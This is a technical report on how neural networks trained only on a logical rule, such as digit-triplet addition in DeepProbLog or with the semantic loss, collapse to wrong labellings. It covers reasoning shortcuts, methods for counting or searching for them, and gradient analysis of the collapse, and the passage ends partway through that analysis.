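# Collapse in neural networks trained only on a logical rule, and the added objectives that prevent it

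## The digit-addition task and the loss that sees only the rule

Neuro-symbolic learning combines neural networks with logical rules. A network turns raw input, such as an image, into symbols, such as digits, and a rule defines how those symbols must relate to one another. The rule can replace labels that people would otherwise write by hand for thousands of images. Rule-only training uses no labels and adjusts the network only to raise the probability that its outputs satisfy the rule.

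Training only on a rule can fail completely. Take three images of handwritten digits showing 3, 5 and 8, and the rule that the third digit is the sum of the first two. A network that labels every image 0 satisfies the rule, because 0 + 0 = 0, so its loss (the number that training minimizes) is zero. Sansone and Manhaeve (2023) use this example in *Learning Symbolic Representations Through Joint Generative and Discriminative Training* and tested it on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Their rule-only network ended up labeling every image 0. Its accuracy was 0.10, roughly the share of zeros among the test images, whether they trained it on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 triplets.

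### The probability that a rule holds

The network here is a classifier that reads one image at a time. It computes ten scores, one for each digit, and a final step called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. That leaves ten positive numbers that sum to 1. Write $p(d \mid x)$ for the probability that the network assigns to digit $d$ on image $x$. The probability of a whole combination of three digits is then the product of three such numbers, one per image. (Multiplying them is a simplification, which van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, criticise but which most systems of this kind make.) The rule probability is the sum of these products over every combination that satisfies the rule:

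$$R = \sum_{a+b\le 9} p(a\mid x_1)\,p(b\mid x_2)\,p(a+b\mid x_3)$$

There are 1,000 ways to assign digits to three images, and 55 of them satisfy the rule. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability for each image therefore has a rule probability $R$ of 0.055. Rule-only training minimises $-\log R$, which is computed without the true digits. This loss is about 2.9 when $R$ is 0.055 and falls towards zero as $R$ approaches 1.

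In a smaller version of the task, 0 and 1 are the only digits, and the three images show 0, 1 and 1. Three combinations satisfy the rule: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 0 = 1. We can compare three networks using made-up probabilities. An unsure network assigns the digit 1 a probability of 0.2 on the first image, 0.6 on the second and 0.7 on the third. On every image, a correct network assigns 0.99 to the true digit and a collapsed network assigns 0.99 to 0.

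| Combination | Unsure network | Correct network | Collapsed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.096 | 0.0001 | 0.9703 |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336 | 0.9703 | 0.0001 |
| 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Rule probability | 0.488 | 0.9705 | 0.9705 |
| Loss | 0.717 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The correct and collapsed networks have exactly the same loss, though the collapsed one misclassifies two images out of three. (Softmax outputs never quite reach 0 or 1, so training can approach a loss of zero but never reach it.) Training on this loss alone therefore does not favor the correct network.

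### How DeepProbLog computes it

One can write the sum out by hand for three digits, but the number of combinations grows rapidly for longer rules, and most work on this problem relies on software that organises the calculation. The best-known example is DeepProbLog, a programming language by Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019). It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts carry probabilities. For example, a ProbLog program might contain the fact that a burglary occurs, with probability 0.1, and the rule that a burglary sets off the alarm. DeepProbLog adds one construct, the neural predicate, whose probabilities come from a neural network. In the addition programs, the neural predicate `digit` links an image to a number, and the programmer writes the addition rule as ordinary logic using this predicate.

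In the worked example, the system must judge whether the digits in two images, one of a 0 and one of a 1, sum to 1. It starts with grounding, in which it reasons backwards from the question and keeps only the instances of the rules that could prove it. These are 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, so the digits from 2 to 9 are excluded. Next the network reads both images. It gives the first image a probability of 0.8 for 0 and 0.1 for 1, and the second image 0.2 for 0 and 0.6 for 1. The system then rewrites the remaining rules as a logical formula and compiles it into a circuit, in which every "and" becomes a multiplication and every "or" an addition. The probability that the digits sum to 1 is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

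Compilation takes the most computation of any step. Adding the probabilities of two alternatives is correct only if they cannot both be true, and multiplying the probabilities of two parts is correct only if they share no variables. An arbitrary formula may violate either condition, so compilation converts it into a circuit that satisfies both.

The same circuit also yields the gradient, that is, how much the answer changes with each of the network's outputs. In the example, raising the probability that the second image is a 1 raises the answer at a rate of 0.8, while raising the probability that it is a 0 does so at a rate of only 0.1. The chain rule carries these rates on into the network's weights $\theta$:

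$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P}\sum_i \frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i}\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \theta}$$

where $P$ is the probability of the query and the $p_i$ are the network's outputs. One network reads all the images, so the contributions from the different images add up. In most of their experiments Manhaeve and colleagues train only on queries that are true, and the loss is then the average of $-\log P$ over those queries.

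### The semantic loss, and why it is the same thing here

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, came to the problem from the other side. They had an ordinary network with an ordinary loss, and wanted an extra term that would penalise outputs that break a known constraint. For a constraint $\alpha$ over true-or-false variables $X_i$, to which the network assigns probabilities $p_i$, they define

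$$L^s(\alpha, p) \propto -\log \sum_{x \models \alpha}\; \prod_{i:\,x \models X_i} p_i \prod_{i:\,x \models \neg X_i} (1-p_i)$$

The sum runs over all assignments $x$ that satisfy the constraint. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a random draw from the network's outputs obeys the constraint. Xu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, this is the only function that meets a short list of axioms. Logically equivalent rules receive the same loss, however they are written. Any definite output that satisfies the constraint has a loss of exactly zero. This second property is usually desirable, since a constraint such as "the output must be a valid ranking" should not favour one ranking over another, but in rule-only training it allows collapse. Xu and colleagues did not propose rule-only training. Their total loss is the existing loss plus a weight times the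 semantic loss, and some of the images in their classification experiments had labels.

When the rule is simply to be true, DeepProbLog's loss and the semantic loss coincide, as Sansone and Manhaeve note for the digit triplets. The reason is easiest to see in the general form that Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, write down. Let $y$ be 1 if the rule holds for an example and 0 if it does not. The cross-entropy loss is

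$$-\,y \log R \;-\; (1-y)\log(1-R)$$

If every training example obeys the rule, $y$ is always 1, so the second term vanishes and the loss is $-\log R$. DeepProbLog computes $R$ from a query and the semantic loss computes it from a constraint, but both add up the same products over the same combinations. For these sums to match, the ten digit variables of each image must be treated as a single ten-way choice. Ten separate true-or-false variables would add factors of $(1-p_i)$, which change the loss when the network is unsure but not when its outputs are definite. The all-zero solution is a minimum with either encoding.

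Researchers disagree about which formula to call the semantic loss. Xu and colleagues define it with one term, and van Krieken and colleagues use the name the same way, as does this report. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires hold that the semantic loss properly includes both terms and call the one-term version truncated. The semantic loss uses an exact probability, but *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) classes it with fuzzy logic, where statements have degrees of truth and "and" and "or" become arithmetic on those degrees. Xu and colleagues contrast it with fuzzy methods, whose loss can change when someone rewrites a rule in an equivalent form.

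### Two addition tasks that are easy to mistake for each other

Most published results on "MNIST addition" concern a sum-label task, in which two digit images come with their sum as a number. This gives the network considerably more help than the triplet task, where a third image replaces the number.

| | Sum-label task | Triplet task |
|---|---|---|
| One example | images of 3 and 5, and the number 8 | images of 3, 5 and 8 |
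| Labels | the sum, but neither digit | none |
| Combinations that satisfy the rule | 9 of 100 for a sum of 8; from 1 to 10 depending on the sum | 55 of 1,000, the same 55 for every example |
| Rule probability if the network reports 0 for everything | 0, unless the sum is 0 | 1 |

In DeepProbLog, the triplet program differs from the sum-label program only in that it also applies `digit` to the third input. In the sum-label task, the target changes from example to example, so a network that reports 0 for everything incurs an enormous loss on the first pair that sums to 8. In the triplet task, the target is always that the rule be true. Manhaeve and colleagues store compiled circuits for reuse, and the sum-label task needs 19 of them, one for each sum from 0 to 18. By the same logic, the triplet task needs only one. Its examples differ only in their images, and a network can ignore those and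 still incur no loss.

Training on sums works nearly as well as training on labels for the digits themselves. With 30,000 pairs, Manhaeve and colleagues report that DeepProbLog predicted 97.2% of test sums correctly, against 93.5% for a conventional network that maps both images directly to a sum. With 300 pairs, the figures were 67.2%, with a wide spread between runs, and 23.6%. DeepProbLog succeeds partly because two images of the same digit $d$ have the label $2d$, and a classifier that classifies each image separately can match that label only by outputting $d$. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) state the general result that, with such a classifier, no wrong solution fits the complete sum-label task. The triplet task has at least one wrong solution that fits, which is to classify every image as zero, and Manhaeve and colleagues had to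 add an entropy term to keep DeepProbLog from learning it.

So success on the sum-label task is not evidence that a method can handle triplets. *MultiplexNet* (2021) notes the difference in a footnote and then uses its own label-free task, in which two more images show the sum as a two-digit number from 00 to 18. Labelling every image as zero would satisfy that rule too. The model still labelled 97.5% of held-out digits correctly, but it was also trained to generate the images, not only to satisfy the rule.

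### Collapse and other reasoning shortcuts

A labelling maps the true digit in an image to the digit that the network reports. The correct labelling maps every digit to itself. A collapse maps several true digits, or all of them, to the same reported digit. Collapse is one kind of reasoning shortcut, which is any wrong labelling that still satisfies the rule on all the training data. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) formally defines a model as taking a reasoning shortcut if it reaches the highest likelihood attainable on the data while its distribution over the underlying symbols differs from the true one.

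A toy case from Marconato and colleagues contains both kinds. The sum-label training set has only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. It misreads all four digits but keeps them distinct, so someone who discovered the mix-up could fix it by renaming the outputs. A network that reads 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 also gets both sums right, but renaming can't fix it because it has collapsed 5 and 2 into a single symbol. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a simple exchange, in which a set of addition constraints on four digits still holds when 1 and 2 are swapped.

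Takemura and Inoue instead distinguish trivial satisfaction of a rule from wrong mappings between images and symbols. Their example of trivial satisfaction uses the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9, and so never learn what a 6 looks like. The all-zero labelling of the triplets fits both descriptions, which is a reason to define collapse by the labelling rather than by how the network came to satisfy the rule.

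According to Marconato and colleagues, a reasoning shortcut does not matter if accurate final labels are all that anyone wants, because the model can still supply them on data like its training data. It does undermine any explanation in terms of the symbols, and any reuse of them. They describe a driving system that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights, and that confuses the two. It stops whenever it should. But if the same network is used in an ambulance, with a rule that permits crossing red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are people in the road.

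The triplet task has no such harmless use. Every training example satisfies the rule, so "true" is always the right answer, and only the digit classifier is useful. Manhaeve and colleagues showed how useful such a classifier can be by placing one from the sum-label task, with no further training, in a program that adds two-digit numbers. The program got 93.4% of the sums right, against 95.2% for a network trained directly on that task. With a collapsed classifier, the same program would answer 0 every time.

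## Checking before training which labellings satisfy the rule

Arithmetic can show whether a rule admits a collapse before any network is trained. Suppose the network classifies one image at a time and outputs the same digit for every image of a given true digit. Its behaviour is then a labelling $L$, a table that lists the output for each of the ten true digits. There are ten billion such tables. Each combination of true digits that occurs in the training data gives one equation, and a labelling satisfies the rule on that data, and so has zero loss, exactly when it satisfies all of these equations.

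### The triplet task has two solutions

Suppose the training data contain all 55 combinations. Then $L$ must satisfy

$$L(a)+L(b)=L(a+b)\qquad\text{whenever } a+b\le 9.$$

Setting $a=b=0$ gives $L(0)+L(0)=L(0)$, so $L(0)=0$. Setting $b=1$ gives $L(a+1)=L(a)+L(1)$, so each step up adds $L(1)$, and $L(n)=n\,L(1)$. Since $L(9)=9\,L(1)$ and the network has no output above 9, $L(1)$ must be 0 or 1. The labelling is correct if $L(1)=1$, while $L(1)=0$ means that every image is labelled 0.

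Total collapse is therefore the only wrong labelling that satisfies the rule everywhere on this task. Swapping two digits, or merging only 3 and 8, breaks the rule for some inputs. A network that treats equal digits alike and has practically no loss has either labelled every digit correctly or collapsed completely.

More triplets would not change this. The argument used only nine of the 55 combinations (0 + 0 = 0 and the eight from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 8 = 9), and the other 46 exclude nothing further. Sansone and Manhaeve's network collapsed with 100 triplets and with 10,000, and there is no algebraic reason to expect a million to prevent this. Removing the digit 0 from both the images and the outputs would help. That leaves 36 combinations and forces $L(1)$ to be at least 1, so only the correct labelling satisfies the rule.

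In the sum-label task the right-hand side is a known number, so the equation becomes $L(a)+L(b)=a+b$. As the previous section explained, a pair of equal digits determines that digit's label, so the ten pairs from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 are enough to force the correct labelling.

### Addition modulo 10 has ten solutions

Now change the rule slightly, so that the third image shows only the last digit of the sum. An example might show 7, 8 and 5. All 100 pairs of digits are now possible, and the equation holds modulo 10. It still follows that $L(0)=0$ and that $L(n)$ is $n\,L(1)$, but the upper limit has gone, because anything above 9 wraps round. Any value $k$ for $L(1)$ works:

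| $k$ | Reported digit for true digits 0 to 9 | Different digits reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 2 4 6 8 0 2 4 6 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 3 6 9 2 5 8 1 4 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 4 8 2 6 0 4 8 2 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 5 0 5 0 5 0 5 0 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 6 2 8 4 0 6 2 8 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 7 4 1 8 5 2 9 6 3 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 8 6 4 2 0 8 6 4 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 0 9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 | 10 |

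Six of these labellings merge digits. The other four keep all ten digits distinct, but only one of them is correct. An added objective that only penalises merging could exclude the six, but it would not favour $k=1$ over $k=3$. On the ordinary triplets, the same objective would leave only the correct labelling, so they are a rather easy test of such objectives.

A quick check, which can miss some shortcuts, is to swap two digits in the correct labelling and see whether the rule still holds. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* proves that if a task has no shortcuts, every such swap breaks the rule. It also gives a counterexample to the converse, in which three symbols form a cycle and the rule still holds when all three are rotated but not when two are swapped. Addition modulo 10 is another counterexample. Each of its three wrong permutations moves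 eight digits, so no single swap finds them.

### What thin data leave open

Each combination missing from the training data removes an equation that the labels would have to satisfy. The toy sum-label set from the previous section contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The first sum leaves ten ways to label 4 and 5, and the second leaves six ways to label 3 and 2, so 60 labellings of the four digits fit. One is correct, 35 others give the four digits distinct labels, and 24 give at least two digits the same label. Marconato and colleagues point out that adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the label of 5 and therefore of 4, and 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes the label of 3 and therefore of 2.

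If images replace the two sums, the same two facts constrain the labels much less. The labels of 2, 3 and 4 determine those of 5 and 9, and the only remaining condition is that those three labels add up to at most 9, which leaves 220 labellings. Missing digits can also create shortcuts that full data exclude. If the triplets never show a digit above 4 but the network can still output labels up to 9, then $4\,L(1)\le 9$ allows $L(1)=2$, and a network that doubles every digit satisfies the rule.

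Networks do learn wrong labellings that satisfy the rule. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the sums of only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall, scaled so that 100 is perfect. A network trained with the semantic loss scored 99.3 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits, and one trained with DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums and 0.1 on the digits.

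### If equal digits need not get equal labels

Everything so far has assumed that a table with ten entries can describe the network's behaviour, but the loss doesn't require this. A network large enough to memorise a training set of $N$ triplets, with no image used twice, can give each triplet any of the 55 satisfying combinations independently of the others. So $55^N$ assignments have zero loss, which is about $10^{174}$ for 100 triplets. The same objection applies to the sum-label task, because a pair that sums to 8 has nine satisfying combinations and a memorising network could give each such pair any of the nine.

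Both proofs therefore assume that a network which gives one image of a 7 a certain label will give other images of a 7 the same label. This is usually a good assumption, and DeepProbLog's high accuracy on unseen sums depends on it. But it rests on the architecture and the way networks generalise, not on the rule.

A network that reads all the images of an example together falls between the ten-entry table and outright memorisation. It can give every example of 3, 5 and 8 the same labels, while the label of the 3 still depends on the other two digits. For the triplets this allows $55^{55}$ zero-loss maps, about $5\times10^{95}$. For the sum-label task with all 100 pairs it allows about $5\times10^{78}$, whereas a network that reads one image at a time has only one solution.

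Marconato and colleagues measured the difference in their 2023 paper. They trained on all digit pairs, with the sums given, until each method had produced 30 models that fitted the sums almost perfectly. When the network could read both images together, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models learned a shortcut, as did 82.9% of those trained with the semantic loss and all of those from Logic Tensor Networks, a system based on fuzzy logic. When the network had to process the digits separately, none of the models from the three methods learned one. The researchers added no data or labels, so the improvement came from the change in architecture alone.

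### The general count

The same paper turns the check into a formula. Write $g$ for a combination of true digits, $\alpha$ for a map from true combinations to reported ones, and $\beta$ for the label that the rule assigns to a combination (the sum in the sum-label task, "true" or "false" in the triplet task). The number of shortcuts is

$$\sum_{\alpha\in\mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{ for every } g\in\mathrm{supp}(G)\Big\}\;-\;1$$

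Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of maps that the network can learn, and $\mathrm{supp}(G)$ is the support, meaning the true combinations that occur in training. The bracket contributes 1 for each map that always yields the right label. The later version by Marconato and colleagues, given here, subtracts the correct map from the count, whereas the 2023 theorem includes it. The result is 1 for the triplets, 0 for the full sum-label task, and 9 for triplets modulo 10.

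The formula assumes that an image determines its digit and that the digits determine the label. Badly written digits violate the first assumption, and a data set with wrong sums violates the second.

The count depends on four things, each corresponding to a part of the formula. One is the rule, $\beta$. Marconato and colleagues compare two tasks with a pair of binary symbols. If the label is $2C_1+C_2$, each of its four values comes from exactly one combination, so no shortcut exists. If the label is "$C_1$ or $C_2$", three combinations all give "true" and the network can confuse them freely. The support matters for the reason already seen with the toy sums. The training objective matters because an extra loss term can exclude maps that satisfy the rule. For instance, a network that must also reconstruct its input has trouble if it has merged two digits.

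The last is the family of maps the network can learn. Suppose the label of two bits is their exclusive or, which is 1 when the bits differ. A network that reads both bits together has 256 possible maps, and 16 of them always give the right label. If the network must instead apply the same function to each bit separately, only two of the 16 remain, the correct map and the one that flips every bit. With three bits, only the correct map remains, because flipping all three changes the parity.

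The choice of logic system does not affect the count. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks differ when a network's outputs are uncertain, but they agree on definite outputs, which are all the count covers. All three therefore have the same definite shortcuts on a given task.

That leaves networks that stay unsure. Could one reach zero loss by spreading its probability over several combinations, even where the count is zero? Marconato and colleagues present a theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) that rules this out under a condition called extremality. Take two combinations $c$ and $c'$ to which the rule gives different labels, and mix them in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, with $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. Extremality requires

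$$\max_y \beta\big(\lambda c+(1-\lambda)c'\big)_y \;<\; \max\Big(\max_y \beta(c)_y,\ \max_y \beta(c')_y\Big)$$

where the subscript $y$ picks out the probability of label $y$. In words, a mixture of combinations with different labels must be less certain of its label than the more certain of the two was. An even mixture of (0, 1) and (0, 2), for example, gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of one half each, where either combination alone would have made its sum certain. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss meet the condition. If the count is zero and extremality holds, then any network that reaches the maximum likelihood has learned the correct digits. The theorem supposes unlimited data, and it says nothing about whether training gets to the maximum.

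On the triplets the count is 1, so the theorem does not apply, and mixtures must be checked separately. Every satisfying combination has the same label, "true", so in principle a mixture of the correct answer and the all-zero answer has zero loss. Marconato and colleagues prove in general that, for probabilistic methods, any mixture of zero-loss solutions has zero loss. They add that a network that multiplies separate probabilities for each image, as the networks here do, cannot represent many of these mixtures. If such a network splits each image's probability evenly between the true digit and 0, the triplet 3, 5, 8 has a rule probability of 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 0.25, and the loss is 1.39.

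No mixture works for these networks. If the first image had two possible digits and the other two images stayed the same, the sum could hold for only one of those digits. Zero loss therefore requires certainty on every image, and the two labellings found by hand are the only ones that achieve it.

### Guarantees from a finite number of examples

Training sets are finite, and networks stop slightly short of zero loss. In *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) ask when low error on the labels implies low error on the digits. They assume that one classifier predicts a digit for each of $M$ images separately and that a known rule turns the $M$ digits into a label.

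Wang and colleagues start from the worst case, in which every training example consists of $M$ copies of the same image, say of a 4. If the classifier reads it as a 7, the mistake shows up only if the rule gives $M$ sevens a different label from $M$ fours. They call a rule $M$-unambiguous if this holds for every two different digits; later papers write $k$-unambiguous. Sums meet this condition, because $M$ times 4 differs from $M$ times 7, and so do products. Exclusive or does not, because two zeros give the same result as two ones.

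They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for learning under every possible distribution of images. If it fails, a classifier can predict every label correctly while misreading every digit. If it holds, the digit error is at most of the order of the label error to the power $1/M$. The exponent is $1/M$ because, when the classifier misreads a small fraction $e$ of images, the only examples certain to expose a mistake are those in which it misreads all $M$ images in the same way, and these make up a fraction of roughly $e^M$.

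A bound on the amount of data follows. With $c$ classes, a digit error below $\epsilon$ and a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of success, it is enough to have

$$m \;\ge\; C_0\,\frac{c^{2M-2}}{\epsilon^{M}}\left(d\,\log(6cMd)\,\log\frac{c^{2M-2}}{\epsilon^{M}}+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

examples and a classifier that fits them all. $C_0$ is an unspecified constant and $d$ is the Natarajan dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifier is. For pairs of digits and a target error of 5%, the leading fraction is 100/0.0025, or 40,000. Sums do much better than this, because changing any single digit changes the sum. For rules with this further property, which Wang and colleagues call 1-unambiguity, the leading factor drops to $1/\epsilon$, or 20. Neither figure is a number of examples, given the unknown constants, but they show how much a responsive rule is worth. In their own experiments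 with weighted sums whose weights were known, the classifier exceeded 98% accuracy even with ten digits per sum.

The triplet task does not qualify. Its rule is true of (0, 0, 0) and false of (1, 1, 1) through (9, 9, 9), so nine different digits share a label. The task also breaks the theorem's assumption that the digits in an example are drawn independently. If they were independent and equally likely, 94.5% of examples would violate the addition rule. In the triplet task, the third digit is always the sum of the first two, so training includes no false examples.

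The condition does catch subtler cases. Suppose the label is only the last digit of a sum. Then 1 + 1 and 6 + 6 have the same label, and the rule is ambiguous. Solving the equations shows that a network can add 5 to every digit, modulo 10, and still get every label right.

But a rule can fail the test and still have no shortcut on a particular data set. Suppose the label is "yes" if the first digit is smaller than the second and "no" otherwise. Two equal digits always give "no", so the rule is as ambiguous as possible. But if all 100 pairs occur, a labelling that satisfies the rule must keep the ten digits in order using only ten outputs, and only the correct labelling does. Passing the test rules out shortcuts under every distribution of images, including unrealistic ones, so someone who knows which combinations the data contain can get a more precise answer by solving the equations.

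### Knowledge complexity

Yang and colleagues (2024), whose analysis Marconato and colleagues set out, score a rule by how much it excludes. Their knowledge complexity is the average number of combinations that are inconsistent with the label:

$$\mathrm{KC}=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,\text{number of combinations } c \text{ inconsistent with } y\,\big]$$

With $|\mathcal{C}|$ combinations in all, it can reach at most $|\mathcal{C}|-1$, and does so when every label leaves just one combination standing. Anywhere below that ceiling, they prove, some network gets every label right while its loss on the underlying symbols grows without limit. (That loss is a negative logarithm, so it goes to infinity as the probability of the true symbol goes to zero.)

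The measure scores the triplet addition task slightly higher than the sum-label one, even though the triplet task admits a total collapse and the sum-label task admits no wrong labelling. Each triplet excludes 945 of 1,000 combinations, which is 94.6% of the ceiling of 999. In the sum-label task, with all digits equally likely, the average label excludes 93.3 of 100, or 94.2% of the ceiling of 99. The theorem is correct in both cases, because it allows any network, including one that memorises. It concerns the $55^N$ problem, and is little use for predicting whether a classifier that treats equal digits alike can collapse.

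### Software for larger rules

This check is easy to do on paper for ten unknowns and one repeated equation, but not for a driving task with 21 symbols and a page of traffic rules. Two tools automate the check.

Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) include a program called countrss in rsbench, their library of benchmark tasks. As Marconato and colleagues explain, the program represents a labelling as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each true value and a column for each reported value. It writes the requirements as a logical formula whose solutions are the admissible grids, then estimates the number of solutions with ApproxMC, an approximate counter whose estimate lies within a chosen margin of the true count with a chosen probability. The program assumes that the network reads each symbol separately. Without this assumption, the formula would need far more variables than current solvers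 can handle.

The input can also become too large because the rsbench method lists every combination of true values, according to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. There are 3,125 combinations for a task with five digits and about 387 million for Kandinsky, a visual-logic benchmark with 18 three-valued symbols.

The 2026 paper offers a different procedure, which asks whether any shortcut exists. It uses answer set programming, in which the programmer states the possible choices and the forbidden outcomes and a solver lists everything that remains. The procedure confirms that the intended labelling satisfies the rule, excludes it, and searches for another. In the language of clingo, the solver used in the paper, the triplet task takes three lines:

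```
digit(0..9).
1 { maps(N,V) : digit(V) } 1 :- digit(N).
:- maps(A,X), maps(B,Y), maps(A+B,Z), X+Y != Z.
```

The second line gives each true digit exactly one reported digit, and the third forbids any violation of the sum. Only two labellings satisfy these lines, the correct one and the all-zero one.

The published algorithm, however, would declare the triplet task free of shortcuts. It adds a line requiring each reported digit to occur exactly once, and its proofs of soundness and completeness cover only such one-to-one labellings. The all-zero labelling is not one-to-one, so the search never considers it. On addition modulo 10 the algorithm would find three of the nine shortcuts. The paper states the restriction openly and reports results both with and without it:

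| Task | Symbols | Shortcuts if symbols may merge | One-to-one shortcuts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half (sums of digits 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-Math (arithmetic) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (the 16-pair sums) | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

Checking for collapse requires the less restrictive search, which allows different digits to share a label. In MNIST-Half, the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get every sum right. The one-to-one search misses this labelling because 2 and 4 are both read as 3.

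Every search in these tests took less than 0.6 seconds, though the solver stopped after 10,000 solutions. In the driving and visual-logic tasks, it used between two and eight hand-made examples instead of the real data, and the authors cut Kandinsky from 18 symbols to eight. Adding examples can only remove solutions, so if a few examples allow no shortcut, the full data set allows none either, but a large count may shrink. No known method is fast on every rule, because the paper proves that deciding whether a task is free of one-to-one shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single wrong labelling that satisfies the rule proves that a shortcut exists and is quick to verify, but no comparably short proof is known for the absence of shortcuts.

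When the search finds a shortcut, the paper's repair procedure fixes the label of one symbol that the shortcut gets wrong, then searches again. MNIST-Half needed one fix and BDD-OIA needed 21. A second driving task, SDD-OIA, still had shortcuts after 100 rounds. For the triplets, one fix is enough as long as the chosen digit is not 0, because the collapsed labelling already labels 0 correctly.

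## How training collapses and how to recognise it

The correct labelling and the all-zero labelling both have zero loss on the triplet task, so comparing their losses cannot explain why training finds the all-zero one. The explanation has to come from the gradient, which determines how an untrained network first changes. The calculations for the digit tasks below are this report's own analysis, followed by published experiments that test parts of it.

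### The gradient on a single score

Let $s_{i,d}$ be the score that the network gives digit $d$ on image $i$, before softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities. Raising this score by a little changes $\log p(d\mid x_i)$ at a rate of $1-p(d\mid x_i)$, and changes the log probability of every other digit at a rate of $-p(d\mid x_i)$. Each combination that satisfies the rule contributes its own probability times one of these two rates to the derivative of $R$. Dividing by $R$ gives the derivative of $\log R$:

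$$\frac{\partial \log R}{\partial s_{i,d}} \;=\; P(\text{image } i \text{ is } d \mid \text{rule}) \;-\; p(d\mid x_i)$$

The first term is the share of the rule probability that comes from combinations with $d$ in position $i$. Training therefore raises a digit's score when that digit is more common among the combinations that satisfy the rule than in the network's output, and lowers it otherwise.

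In the two-digit example, the images show 0, 1 and 1, and the unsure network gave the digit 1 probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Conditioning on the rule changes these to 0.11, 0.69 and 0.80. All three move towards the truth because the network already gave the correct digits higher probability, and the rule increased it further. If the network had favoured the wrong digits, the rule could have increased their probability in the same way.

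Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt published an equivalent formula for true-or-false variables in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024). If the network gives a variable probability $w$ of being true, their gradient averages over the satisfying assignments, adding $1/w$ where the variable is true and subtracting $1/(1-w)$ where it is false. Multiplying by $w(1-w)$, the slope of the sigmoid function that produces $w$ from a score, gives the probability that the variable is true given the rule, minus $w$. They wanted to handle rules too large for exact calculation, for which one can draw satisfying assignments at random, in proportion to their probability, and count how often each variable is true. The number of draws needed for a given relative accuracy does not grow with the size of the rule, provided that the probability given the rule differs from $w$ by at least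 some fixed margin.

### From an even start towards zero

An untrained network gives each digit roughly 10% on every image. The rule probability is then 55/1000 and the loss is 2.90. All 55 satisfying combinations are equally probable, so finding the probabilities given the rule is a matter of counting. Digit $d$ stands first in $10-d$ of the combinations, second in another $10-d$, and third in $d+1$. Averaged over the three positions, its probability given the rule is

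$$\frac{2(10-d)+(d+1)}{3\times 55}=\frac{21-d}{165}$$

which is 12.7% for 0 and falls steadily to 7.3% for 9. Small digits are more common simply because two of the three positions hold the numbers being added.

The last layer of a typical classifier adds a constant, called a bias, to each of the ten scores. The same ten biases apply to every image, so the gradient of each bias is the sum of its gradients for the three images in the triplet. The bias for 0 has a gradient of 3 × (0.127 − 0.1), or 0.08, and the bias for 9 has −0.08. These values do not depend on what the images show.

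Suppose the network gives the same output for every image, and at each step we replace that output with its averaged probabilities given the rule. This is a step of expectation-maximisation, a standard method that never lowers the rule probability. It is larger than a gradient step, but it moves the probabilities in the direction in which the gradient moves the scores. The probability of 0 rises from 10% to 12.7%, then to 15.6% and 19.2%, while the rule probability rises from 0.055 to 0.060 and then 0.068.

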